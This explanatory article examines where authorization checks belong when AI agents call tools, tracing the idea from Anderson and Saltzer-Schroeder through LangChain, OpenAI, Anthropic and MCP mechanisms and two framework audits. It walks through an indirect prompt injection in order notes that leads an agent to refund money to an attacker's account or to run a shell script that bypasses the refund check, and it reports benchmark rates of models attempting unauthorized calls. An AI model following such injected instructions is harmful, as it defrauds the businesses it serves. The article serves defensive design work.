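# Complete mediation for AI agent actions when security checks are optional library calls

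## What complete mediation demands of an AI agent

Complete mediation is a computer security principle that requires a system to check that every access to every protected object is authorized. A mechanism that does this checking is usually called a reference monitor. Both ideas date from the early 1970s, when many users shared one large computer. They have come back into use with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out.

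An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that a developer writes and registers with an agent framework (the library that connects the model to the functions). A tool might issue a refund or send an email. Most frameworks leave it to the developer to call an authorization check before a tool runs. A developer may forget the call in some or all tools, and the agent will work just as well in testing. People who build and study agents disagree about where to put the check so that no action can bypass it.

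### The reference monitor

The standard statement of the idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Because some of them could write and run their own programs, Anderson considered the main threat to be a legitimate user with hostile intentions, who could write a program to bypass or suspend the controls. Locks and guarded terminals cannot stop such a user. Whatever controls the running of programs must therefore restrict each program to the data and other programs that its user is allowed to access.

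Anderson's reference monitor compares every reference by any program to any program, data or device with a list of authorized references. The mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements. First, it must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can alter. Second, it must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Every exemption therefore enlarges what is now called the trusted computing base, which is all the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Third, the mechanism must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. Anderson argued that without full analysis nobody can know that the check works in all cases, so there is no basis for certifying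 the system.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, acting as a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to go through the GCOS supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

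*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder added that designers should be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then.

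Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles are closely related to complete mediation. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone through and may go unnoticed. Engineers now say that such a mechanism "fails closed", and also use the term for a check that refuses the action when the check itself breaks. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple, because unwanted access paths do not show up in normal use and only inspection will find them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at that part of the design.

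### One step of an agent

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, and other software acts on it.

Suppose an online shop's support agent has four tools: look up an order, issue a refund, send an email, and run a shell command (a line of text that the server's operating system executes). A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The application sends the model this message and a list of the tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model returns a tool call containing the name of the refund function and its arguments, which are an order number, an amount and a destination account. The dispatcher, the part of the framework that receives tool calls, looks up the function by name and runs it with those arguments. The function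 sends a request to the payment provider, and the money is transferred. This transfer is the effect, the change in the outside world that the shop cares about. The dispatcher then returns the function's result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide for GPT models lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do. Its sample code matches the name in the tool call to a known function, unpacks the arguments and runs the function without an authorization check. That is reasonable in teaching code whose example function returns a horoscope, but a developer who wants a check has to add one.

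The shell tool goes through the same loop. Anthropic publishes a schema for shell commands, and the developer's application executes them. The dispatcher treats each command like any other tool call, although its argument is a whole program.

### The model as an untrusted component

This would all be harmless if the model proposed only what the shop wanted, but the model also reads text written by strangers. Suppose an attacker places an order and writes in the delivery notes that refunds for this order must go to a different account. The look-up tool returns the notes with the rest of the order, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agent authorization, assumes such an attacker, who can place instructions in documents, messages or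 tool results and so influence which operations the agent proposes, with what arguments and in what order. The monitor in that design must block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) draws the boundary in the same place. The framework and the tools are inside it, and the model is outside, as an "untrusted parser and planner" of text that an attacker may have written. A companion benchmark presented the attacker's instruction as a necessary part of the user's task and counted how often models attempted the unauthorized call. Twelve cheaper models of the sort that firms use for high-volume work did so at an average rate of 60 percent, and fifteen flagship models at 19 percent. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, come from a single benchmark, and vary widely within both groups. One flagship never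 attempted the call, but a different attack might still work on it, and an attacker can usually try again. Mellafe Zuvic also points out that a model with a backdoor hidden in its weights produces the same result as an injected one, a bad tool call, so a check on the call need not depend on finding the cause.

The planted note could lead the support agent to do either of two things:

- Action (a): the model calls the refund tool and gives the attacker's account as the destination.
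- Action (b): the model calls the shell tool with a short script, and the script sends the same payment request to the provider, using the payment key that the agent's own process holds.

The same money reaches the same account in both cases. Any proposed defence has to deal with both.

Two kinds of control apply to these actions, and developers often confuse them. Capability gating decides in advance which tools an agent may use. Per-call authorization decides whether to allow a particular call, with its actual argument values. Gating can't stop action (a), because the agent's job is to issue refunds and it needs the refund tool. The schema doesn't help either, since it can reject a malformed account number but the attacker's number is well formed. A per-call check would compare the destination with the account that paid for the order and refuse the call if they differ. In an audit of three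 agent toolkits, Mellafe Zuvic found that all three had gating by default and none had a fail-closed per-call check by default. Gating can stop action (b), but only by removing the shell tool, which means the shop loses whatever it wanted the shell for.

The per-call check must get its facts from a source the attacker cannot write to. If the model supplied the list of approved accounts, the note that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no element of the policy come from model output at any stage, even when someone drafts the policy offline. Applied to agents, Anderson's tamper-proof requirement covers the data the check relies on as well as its code, because the attacker's text can reach that data.

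### The confused deputy

What happens in action (a) is called the confused deputy problem, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

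A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. The support agent is in the same position because it holds the shop's payment key and processes text from customers. In action (a), it uses the shop's authority to carry out an attacker's request.

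In Hardy's story, the operating system checked the access and allowed it, because it tested the compiler's authority even though the request originated with the user. Checking every access is therefore necessary but not enough. Complete mediation also requires identifying the source of each request, and the system at Tymshare failed to do that.

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. Capability gating is a largely different idea despite the shared word. A user who holds no token for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the confusion cannot arise. OpenAI's guide recommends a small version of the same idea, though as a way to reduce the model's work: developers should leave out arguments the application already knows. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu,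 the refund function should take no parameters, and the application's own code should fill in the order number. Text in the delivery notes then cannot change the order number. Filling in the destination account the same way would stop action (a), but not the script in action (b).

### A check on every path

"Always invoked" describes a running system, so testing a program for it requires a version defined in terms of the program's code. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Complete Mediation*, supplied one for the Linux kernel, where developers had placed authorization hooks (calls to a security module) by hand at many points in the source. They needed to verify that a hook runs on an object, such as a file or a socket, before the kernel uses that object in any operation that needs protection. This means finding where the code first assigns the variable that stands for the object, finding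 every such operation, and tracing all the paths between them to confirm that each contains a check. The variable must also keep its value after the check, because otherwise the kernel could check one file and open another.

The same definition applies to an agent. Its program can be represented as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow leads to an operation that can come next. Let *s* be the start of the program, *E* the operations that cause protected effects, and *C* the checks. Mediation is complete if every path from *s* to a member of *E* passes through a check in *C* on that same effect, and nothing alters the effect's details afterwards. Equivalently, deleting the nodes in *C* leaves no path from *s* to *E*, which makes *C* what graph theorists call a cut.

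An authorization function in a library cannot provide complete mediation, however good its decisions are. Every path must include a call to the function, and it is up to the developer to add those calls. Suppose the shop's developer has put a correct check at the top of the refund function. Action (a) fails because it goes through that function, but action (b) succeeds because it reaches the payment provider through the shell, where there is no check. A tool for analysing source code could not trace the whole shell path either, because the script does not exist until the model writes it.

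Under Anderson's rule, a check inside a database query program can be sufficient if it covers all references to the data and if users have only the query program and "cannot use them (or the system) to do general programming". An agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and send email resembles the query program, so careful checks inside those three tools might be enough. A shell, however, lets the agent do general programming. Hardy remarked that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later gave it the extra permission. Similarly, the check in the refund function could be complete for a year and stop being complete when a colleague adds the shell tool, even if nobody changes the refund code.

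An operation can also have a check but not the right one. *Complete Authorization*, a companion part of the 2002 kernel study, observes that one operation may need several checks, all of which must come before it on every path. A refund might need one check on the destination and another on the amount. Listing the required checks is the difficult part, and once that is done, verifying them is much like verifying mediation.

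Agents add further paths when they can work through several interfaces. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe an agent with permission to grant someone read access to a code repository. The graphical dialog for granting access has a guard, but an equivalent command reaches the same stored data through an unregistered handler. They propose listing every route that can cause an effect, showing that every listed route passes through a check, and tying each approval to one route, so that an approval obtained in the dialog is not valid on the command line. Their reference system has 60 routes over five interfaces. The guarantee covers only the listed routes, and the method does not discover routes missing from the list.

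Other recent designs have the same limit. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) specifies a permit that an action must carry. It separates the claim that a valid action requires a permit from the claim that every path able to produce the effect requires one, and the specification establishes only the first. An agent could still use an unguarded administrative interface, a different tool, or a credential of its own, as the script in action (b) does. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a formal theory of delegated authority, likewise treats exclusive control of a resource as a property of the deployment. The proofs behind *Agenra* assume that all relevant sends and writes pass through points in its model.

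Some authors do argue that their monitors meet Anderson's requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that runs in a separate process, applies four layers of fixed rules, and is the only proxy between the model and a tool server that uses MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools). It meets the "always invoked" requirement because the assumed deployment has no other path to the tools. If the shop put its refund tool behind this proxy but ran the shell tool outside it, the argument would fail for action (b). The monitor in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) checks every tool call and doesn't use the model to decide. In the shop, such a monitor would also run before the shell command, but it would check only the command, and the payment would happen later, inside the script, so covering every tool call is weaker than covering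 every effect.

### Five places for the check

An enforcement point is the place in a system where an action is stopped or let through. Designers have proposed five for agents:

- In the tool's own code, the developer writes a call to an authorization function before the line that moves the money.
- In the dispatcher, the framework runs a hook or middleware function before every tool call (framework-level interception).
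- In the program as a whole, a compiler or rewriting tool inserts a check before each security-relevant operation (an inline reference monitor).
- In the operating system or virtual machine, a sandbox limits the files, processes and network addresses that the agent's programs can reach.
- In a gateway, a separate service holds the payment key and decides on each request before passing it to the provider.

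## The view that the developer should call the check

The makers of most agent frameworks hold that the application's developer should put the check in the tool's own code. Their main reason is that the framework lacks the facts needed to decide. Whether the support agent may send a refund to a given account depends on who the customer is, which account paid for the order and whether the shop has already refunded it. It may also depend on the tenant, if several client businesses share one installation of the software. These facts are in the shop's database, but a general framework receives only a function name and some arguments, so it cannot tell a refund that follows the shop's rules from one that breaks them.

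In practice, the developer writes the rule as ordinary code at the top of the refund function. For example, the code might check that the refund is going to the account that paid. The function also has to know which customer is asking, and the model must not supply that information. Frameworks help with this. In LangChain, a widely used open-source framework, a developer can mark an argument as injected. LangChain's base class for tools then leaves that argument out of the schema shown to the model, and application code supplies the value.

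### The end-to-end argument

The general form of this reasoning comes from network design. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends of the connection. For these functions, a lower layer of the system can offer at most a partial version, which may still be useful for performance.

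Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disk may return wrong data, software may garble a block, the network may drop or change packets, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors, so the program must still read the finished copy back from the second disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. That comparison also catches network errors, so making the network more reliable only reduces the number of retries.

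The example closest to the shop concerns duplicate messages. A network can discard a second copy that it created by accident. But when a user gets no response and sends the request again, nothing at the network level marks the two messages as the same request, so only the application can identify the duplicate. A dispatcher that receives two identical refund calls has the same problem, because the second call could be a retry or a refund for a second damaged parcel.

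The paper also describes a failure at MIT, where a network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways and application programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. One gateway then began swapping a pair of bytes about once per million bytes while copying data internally, where no checksum applied. Source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to compare the damaged files with old listings by hand. Supporters of developer-written checks can take this as a warning that if a framework checked some things, developers would assume it checked everything. But the programmers at MIT had also left out the one check that only they could supply. The end-to-end argument establishes where a complete check has to be, but it doesn't ensure that developers will write one.

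Saltzer and colleagues themselves limited the argument. They wanted applications to encrypt their own data, but accepted that the network might also encrypt everything to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately leaking information. They treated this as a separate requirement from checking a user's right to particular data, and thought that neither mechanism could fully meet both. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, also stresses trust as a criterion for where to implement a function. In the shop, the refund function is a trusted endpoint with the information needed to check action (a). The script in action (b) is a misbehaving program, so the original paper's reasoning supports a control underneath the application as well.

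### What framework makers ask of developers

Microsoft's safety guidance for its Agent Framework perhaps states this view most clearly. It describes security as a shared responsibility in which the framework provides building blocks and developers validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools. It tells developers to treat arguments from the model as untrusted, like user input in a web API, and to compare them with known-good values instead of filtering out known-bad ones. By default, the framework runs every tool without asking for approval. Developers can turn approval on, and Microsoft recommends it for tools that make purchases, send messages or do something irreversible. The framework sets no limits on input length or request rates because it "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario", a reason that applies even more strongly to refunds.

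LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow. If a database login can delete data, they should expect the model to delete data. The policy recommends narrow permissions, read-only credentials and sandboxing, preferably in combination. Most of these restrict the agent in advance, much as capability gating does, and they provide much of the protection needed for an agent that only reads. However, a key restricted to refunds still allows a refund to the attacker. The policy's closest equivalent to per-call authorization is its advice to confine an agent to files that are safe to read or write.

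The maintainers of LlamaIndex, another open-source framework, took a similar position in a dispute over a vulnerability report from JDP Security. According to JDP Security (2026), the maintainers initially replied that security boundaries in the environment are the user's responsibility.

According to the agent documentation for Drupal, a content management system, if a developer fails to set the permission on the tool that deletes content, the agent can delete anything the current user has access to, regardless of role. As a remedy, Drupal requires automated tests of user roles for every tool the documentation lists.

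### Authorization in MCP

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. An MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's application calls them. The protocol's overview requires applications to obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It asks implementors to build consent and authorization into their own applications.

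Authorization is still optional in the current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", as did Model Context Protocol (2025) in March 2025. The maintainers have scheduled the next two releases for March and September 2027.

A server that implements authorization over HTTP should follow OAuth, a standard in which a user approves access and the client then presents a token with every request. The server must confirm that the token is valid and that the issuer meant it for this server. Tokens carry scopes, such as permission to write files, and the server can refuse a request whose token lacks the right one. The specification also allows, but does not require, a server to determine the necessary scopes from a request's arguments, so a payment server could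 require a special scope for refunds to a new account. A server that required only a general refund scope would accept the call in action (a), because the agent's token is genuine.

This scheme does not cover servers that run as local programs and communicate with the client over standard input and output. These servers are supposed to read their credentials from the environment, which is the group of settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. If the shop ran its payment server this way and gave the shell tool the same environment, the script in action (b) could read the payment key from it.

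The written rules for tools are stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement "proper access controls" but only recommends having a human who can deny calls. When a server gives the model an identifier to pass back in later calls, such as a shopping basket number, *Tools* advises the server to treat it as "a name, not a capability" and to check the caller's authority over it on every call. This advice comes close to complete mediation. Hardy's compiler did not distinguish names from capabilities, so naming the billing file was enough to have it overwritten.

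With MCP it is also less clear who "the developer" is. The payment provider might write the server while the shop writes the client. The provider knows which account paid for the order but has not seen the conversation with the customer. The shop may assume that the provider checks destinations, much as the programmers at MIT relied on the gateways.

### The path of a tool call through LangChain

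Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which found capability gating but no per-call check in three toolkits, was a reading of public source code at fixed versions. The toolkits were LangChain with its companion library LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic asked whether any code examines the concrete argument values after the model emits a call and before the effect, and refuses the call if no rule allows it. In LangGraph, the attacker's refund in action (a) would take this route:

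1. The model returns a message containing the call, with the name of the refund function, the order number, the amount and the attacker's account.
2. The dispatcher, a class named ToolNode, looks up the name in its table of registered tools. Capability gating takes effect here, because a tool that is not in the table cannot run.
3. If the developer has supplied a wrapper, ToolNode passes it the request and a function that executes the tool. The wrapper can decline to call that function. In LangChain's *ToolNode* reference the wrapper defaults to "None", so normally nothing happens at this step.
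4. The tool's base class notifies any callbacks, which are functions that developers register to follow what the agent is doing.
5. The base class validates the arguments against the tool's schema. The attacker's account number has the right format and passes.
6. The base class calls the developer's refund function with those arguments, and the money moves.

The order of the last three steps comes from LangChain's published source for an earlier release than the audited one. Mellafe Zuvic also found that no default hook between validation and execution in the later code checks the values against a policy. The older LangChain dispatcher uses a different lookup table but ends in the same base class.

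Using the callback in step 4 as the check would be a mistake, even though it receives the tool's name and inputs. Mellafe Zuvic classes callbacks as a means of observation because their return value cannot veto the call. Throwing an exception in the callback does not stop the call by default either, because LangChain passes the exception to the caller only when *raise_error* is on, and it is off by default. ToolNode, however, re-raises errors from a tool's own code by default, so a check inside the refund function can stop the refund by throwing an exception before the payment line. This may also stop the agent's whole run unless the developer handles the error.

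The wrapper in step 3 is the better place for a check in the framework. LangChain documents the wrapper's ability to execute a tool several times as a way to retry calls, and a developer can also use the wrapper to refuse them. But the developer still has to know about this option, write a wrapper and pass it in.

LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow has a shorter dispatch step, which checks that the named tool exists and then calls it with the model's arguments. The schema describes only the shape of those arguments. If the tool does not exist, the workflow returns a message to the model that the tool was not found and does not record a security event. A human can approve a call only if the tool's author wrote an approval step into the tool.

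The Stripe toolkit is the most sensitive of the three because it handles payments. It has a fixed list of permitted actions, and developers can use a Stripe key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, the public code forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and redirect address the model supplies. The audit did not cover any internal checks that Stripe's remote MCP server may have.

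Mellafe Zuvic also tested this path by running LangChain's real dispatcher with a simulated merchant. A fixed model output contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and the dispatcher ran the tool and changed it. The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. Because the output was fixed, the experiment tests the framework, not the model. It confirms what the source code implies about an application with no check of its own, but it doesn't measure how many real applications lack one.

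### A second audit

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined an overlapping set of frameworks, with more attention to agents that hand work to other agents. Both authors work for VotalAI, whose commercial product, LLM Shield, supplies the kind of control that they report missing, so they have an interest in the result. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and from this they derive eight requirements:

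- Provenance: every agent's authority is traceable to a grant by a human.
- Attenuation: an agent that delegates can only narrow the authority it passes on.
- Bound credentials: a stolen token does not work from another program.
- Short lifetimes: credentials expire quickly.
- Rotation: keys and secrets change automatically.
- Revocation: a withdrawal of authority promptly reaches every enforcement point.
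- Audit: a tamper-evident record links each privileged action to its chain of delegation.
- Model-independent enforcement: infrastructure makes the authorization decision, and the model never does.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement central, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it. They tested four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that escalates its own permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. They ran a real LangGraph workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model. They inspected the classes that execute tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, two frameworks for teams of agents, and read the July 2026 authorization specification for MCP. In the table, "open" means the default configuration does not prevent the attack.

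| System | Method | Confused deputy | Stolen token | Escalation | Compromised sub-agent | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Executed | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Code inspected | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Code inspected | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
| MCP authorization | Specification read | Open | Partly prevented | Open | Open | One in full, five in part |

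Short credential lifetimes are the only requirement that MCP fully meets. It partially protects against stolen tokens by requiring that a token be valid only for the server it was issued for.

The rows for the three frameworks are credible because it is easy to confirm from the code that they lack an authorization layer. The MCP row is less reliable. The paper rates MCP again in a comparison of identity standards, with different marks for rotation, revocation and audit. Both ratings also describe servers that implement the optional authorization, and a server without it would have none of these protections. The paper's other demonstration is weak evidence about real products. Dantuluri and Sundi built a "default runtime" that gives every agent the same broad credential and lets the model decide what to allow, so the success of all four attacks was more or less guaranteed.

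LangGraph is the only framework that both audits cover. Dantuluri and Sundi treat the audits' agreement on LangGraph as corroboration, although they find no confinement in it while Mellafe Zuvic finds capability gating. The two audits probably define their terms differently. A LangGraph agent cannot run a tool that its developer never registered, but once the tool is registered, the default setup does not restrict the agent's use of it. Dantuluri and Sundi's remedy is a broker that issues narrow tokens for each delegated task.

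### The design against Anderson's requirements

A check in the tool's own code helps meet the "always invoked" requirement because it runs whenever anything calls the refund function, including a scheduled job or another program that never goes through the dispatcher. But it protects only the functions that contain it, so developers must remember to add it to every tool that causes effects, including each new one. The design therefore fails the requirement in general, though a particular application can still satisfy it if its developers are careful and its tools are the only route to the protected resources.

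Action (a) is the best case for this design because the developer has the order record at hand and can write a precise rule. No other enforcement point starts with better information. But if the developer forgets the check, the call follows the six steps above and the attacker gets the money.

Action (b) is much harder to check. The developer could put a check at the top of the shell tool's function too, but it would have to predict from a line of text what an arbitrary program will do. A short list of permitted commands would work if the shop needed only a few, but the agent would then no longer have a general shell. For anything broader, the developer has no practical rule to write. LangChain's policy suggests running an agent that has file access inside a container, which moves enforcement from the tool's code to the operating system.

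Whether the check is tamper-proof depends on the agent's other tools. The check runs in the same process as the rest of the application, and an attacker who controls only text cannot rewrite it directly. But a vulnerability that JDP Security reported in LlamaIndex shows how such an attacker could change the application's code through the agent. The model supplies a file path that leads out of the intended directory, and the agent overwrites its host application's source code. Any authorization check in that code would be open to the same attack. The shop's shell tool creates a similar risk if the agent's account has permission to change the application's files.

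Verifying one check is much easier than verifying the whole set. A refund rule takes a few lines, and a developer can test it by submitting the attacker's account and confirming that the refund is refused. To establish complete mediation, a reviewer has to read every tool and library that could reach the payment provider, because all of that code belongs to the trusted computing base. This is manageable for a support agent with three tools and no shell. Tests like Drupal's reduce the work for the tools they cover, but they don't help with a tool that someone adds without a test.

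### Who is responsible for the gap

Supporters of this design can reply to both audits that the frameworks were never presented as authorization systems, so a missing check is a failure of the deployment. Dantuluri and Sundi accept that none of the frameworks was presented that way. Mellafe Zuvic describes the findings as documented design choices that leave complete mediation to the integrator, and does not report them as vulnerabilities. Software libraries commonly divide the work this way. For example, developers don't generally expect a database driver to decide which rows a customer may read.

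LangChain's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of security flaws, covers code vulnerabilities in default behaviour and common configurations. It generally excludes findings that appear only in unusual or deliberately insecure setups. A refund agent without a check does not fit either category well, because LangChain's code works as its makers intended and the shop probably did not choose to be insecure.

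The reply is convincing about blame. Anderson's requirements apply to a running system, and a library that leaves the check to its user neither meets nor violates them on its own. But the shop loses its money whoever was at fault, and the reply gives no reason to expect deployed agents to contain the check. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40 percent exposed tools with no authentication.

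The argument from knowledge also does not establish that the developer should call the check. A framework cannot know which account may receive a refund, but it could refuse to run any tool for which the developer has registered no rule. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, and it requires no knowledge of the shop. Framework makers can object that many tools only read harmless data, so registering rules for them would be extra work with no benefit. Saltzer and colleagues raised a similar objection to putting functions in lower layers. A developer in a hurry could also register a rule that allows everything. A reviewer can at least search for such rules, whereas finding a missing check means reading all the tools.

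## The view that the framework should check every tool call

Supporters of framework-level interception want the dispatcher to run an authorization check before every tool call. Every call the model makes goes through the dispatcher before it reaches a tool, so a single check there can cover the refund tool, the email tool and any tool added later, without changes to the tools themselves. This matters most for tools that the shop didn't write, such as those on a payment provider's MCP server, because the shop can't add checks to their code.

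The dispatcher also has more information than the layers below it. It receives a refund's amount and destination as separate, typed values, whereas the operating system handles encrypted bytes sent to a network address. It can also use the session, which includes the signed-in customer, the original request and the agent's earlier calls. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares four places to build a monitor for agents and rates code inside the agent's own runtime highest for context. In its example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to send email. Reading the records and then emailing a stranger could leak data, but a check that considers each call separately would allow both.

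Only the application has the facts to judge a refund, but the shop can write the rule and have the dispatcher run it. For example, the shop could supply a function that looks up the paying account in the order database, and the dispatcher could call it before each refund.

The framework has to offer a place to attach such a function, and some don't. In a forum answer to *What is the proper way to intercept tool calls*, the iOS engineer Divya Ravi reports that Apple's framework had no middleware to intercept all tool calls, and suggests a small wrapper that every tool adopts. Developers would then have to remember to add the wrapper to each new tool, as they do with a check in the tool's own code.

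### Hooks, guardrails and permission rules

LangChain intercepts tool calls in the wrapper around tool execution. LangChain's *Custom middleware* distinguishes hooks that run at fixed points in the agent's loop from hooks that run around each model call or tool call. According to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*, the wrapper can read the agent's state, and several wrappers can be nested, with the first one defined on the outside. Wrappers can also modify calls, so the authorization wrapper should be the innermost. Otherwise, another wrapper could change the destination account after the check has passed.

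LangChain also supplies ready-made middleware for human approval. The developer lists the tools that need review, and LangChain pauses every call to them by default. The developer can also set a condition on the arguments, so the shop could pause only refunds whose destination differs from the paying account. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it or answer in the tool's place. Tools not on the list run immediately.

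OpenAI's Agents SDK (a software development kit for building agents) can control tool calls in two ways. A tool guardrail is a function that runs before a tool and can allow the call, reject it with a message or stop the whole run. An approval pauses the run until a person or the application's code decides. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* gives an example in which an email tool needs approval only if the subject line mentions a refund. A reviewer can also approve all future calls to a tool. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an earlier check applies here, because the next refund may go to a different account.

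The SDK also has input guardrails, but they would be the wrong place for this check. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that they examine the user's initial message and by default run alongside the model, so a tool may run before a guardrail flags the message. The attacker's note arrives later, in the result of the order look-up, so an input guardrail would not examine it.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK combines hooks with permission rules. A hook for the moment before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments, and if several hooks disagree, a denial wins. According to Anthropic, the SDK then takes a call through these steps:

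1. Hooks can deny the call. If a hook allows it, the SDK still applies the deny and ask rules.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to an approval callback that the application supplies.
4. The permission mode applies. One mode, *bypassPermissions*, approves nearly every call that gets this far.
5. Allow rules approve any call that matches them.
6. The approval callback decides on the calls that remain.

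Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an add-on for agent frameworks from Microsoft and other companies. It sits between an MCP client and the tool servers and checks each call against written rules before the call runs. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspects results before they reach the model. Microsoft lists adapters for more than 20 frameworks, including LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit. In April 2026, it described the toolkit as a public preview. To show the need for the toolkit, Microsoft ran an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in which only written safety instructions restrained the model. It measured a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent.

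The table gives each mechanism's default, coverage and failure behaviour according to its makers.

| Mechanism | On by default? | Tool calls covered | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain wrapper | No | Every tool call | The error propagates unless the developer has configured error handling |
| OpenAI tool guardrail | No | Function tools that carry one; not hosted, computer, shell or file-patching tools | Left to the developer |
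| OpenAI approval | No | Function tools, agents used as tools, local shell and file-patching tools, MCP servers | The run stays paused until someone decides |
| Anthropic hook | No | Every tool, or those whose names match a pattern | After a crash the call goes on to the permission rules; after a timeout the SDK blocks it |
| Anthropic permission rules | Yes | Every tool, though some calls need no approval, such as reading files in the working directory | The SDK denies a call that needs approval and has none |
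| Microsoft toolkit | No | MCP calls, and calls in frameworks with an adapter | Not specified in the announcement |

OpenAI says its tool guardrails also do not apply when one agent hands the conversation to another. Approvals are not available for shells that run in OpenAI's hosted environments. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

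LangChain runs a tool only if the wrapper executes it, so a wrapper that crashes first stops the call. In the Claude SDK, the call continues unless a hook denies it, even if the hook crashes. If an allow rule covers the refund tool, the attacker then gets the money. Developers can change this by setting the *onFailure* option to "block". Anthropic warns that the option has no effect if the callback catches its own error and returns an empty result, because the SDK treats an empty result as no decision.

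### Optional hooks and mandatory policies

Of the mechanisms in the table, only the Claude SDK's permission rules have any effect before a developer sets them up. The others still depend on the developer remembering an optional call. With a LangChain wrapper or a Claude hook, the developer has to remember it once per application rather than once per tool. An OpenAI tool guardrail has to be attached to each tool separately. OpenAI recommends putting validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect", which is close to the view that the developer should call the check.

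A framework can therefore intercept every tool call without checking it. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework that executes all tool calls through its hook system and stops at the first hook that rejects a call, but the hooks are optional. If the shop registered none, the attacker's refund would pass through the hook system to the payment provider unchecked.

The check stops being optional only if the dispatcher refuses to run any tool that has no policy, because a developer who forgets the policy then finds out in testing. Snowflake, a data company, documents a version of this in *Handle approvals and user input*, where a request fails if a call needs permission and the application has not supplied an approval callback. The Claude SDK's default mode works similarly. Mellafe Zuvic's audit found no fail-closed check on argument values in three toolkits, but it did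 not cover Snowflake's product or the Claude SDK.

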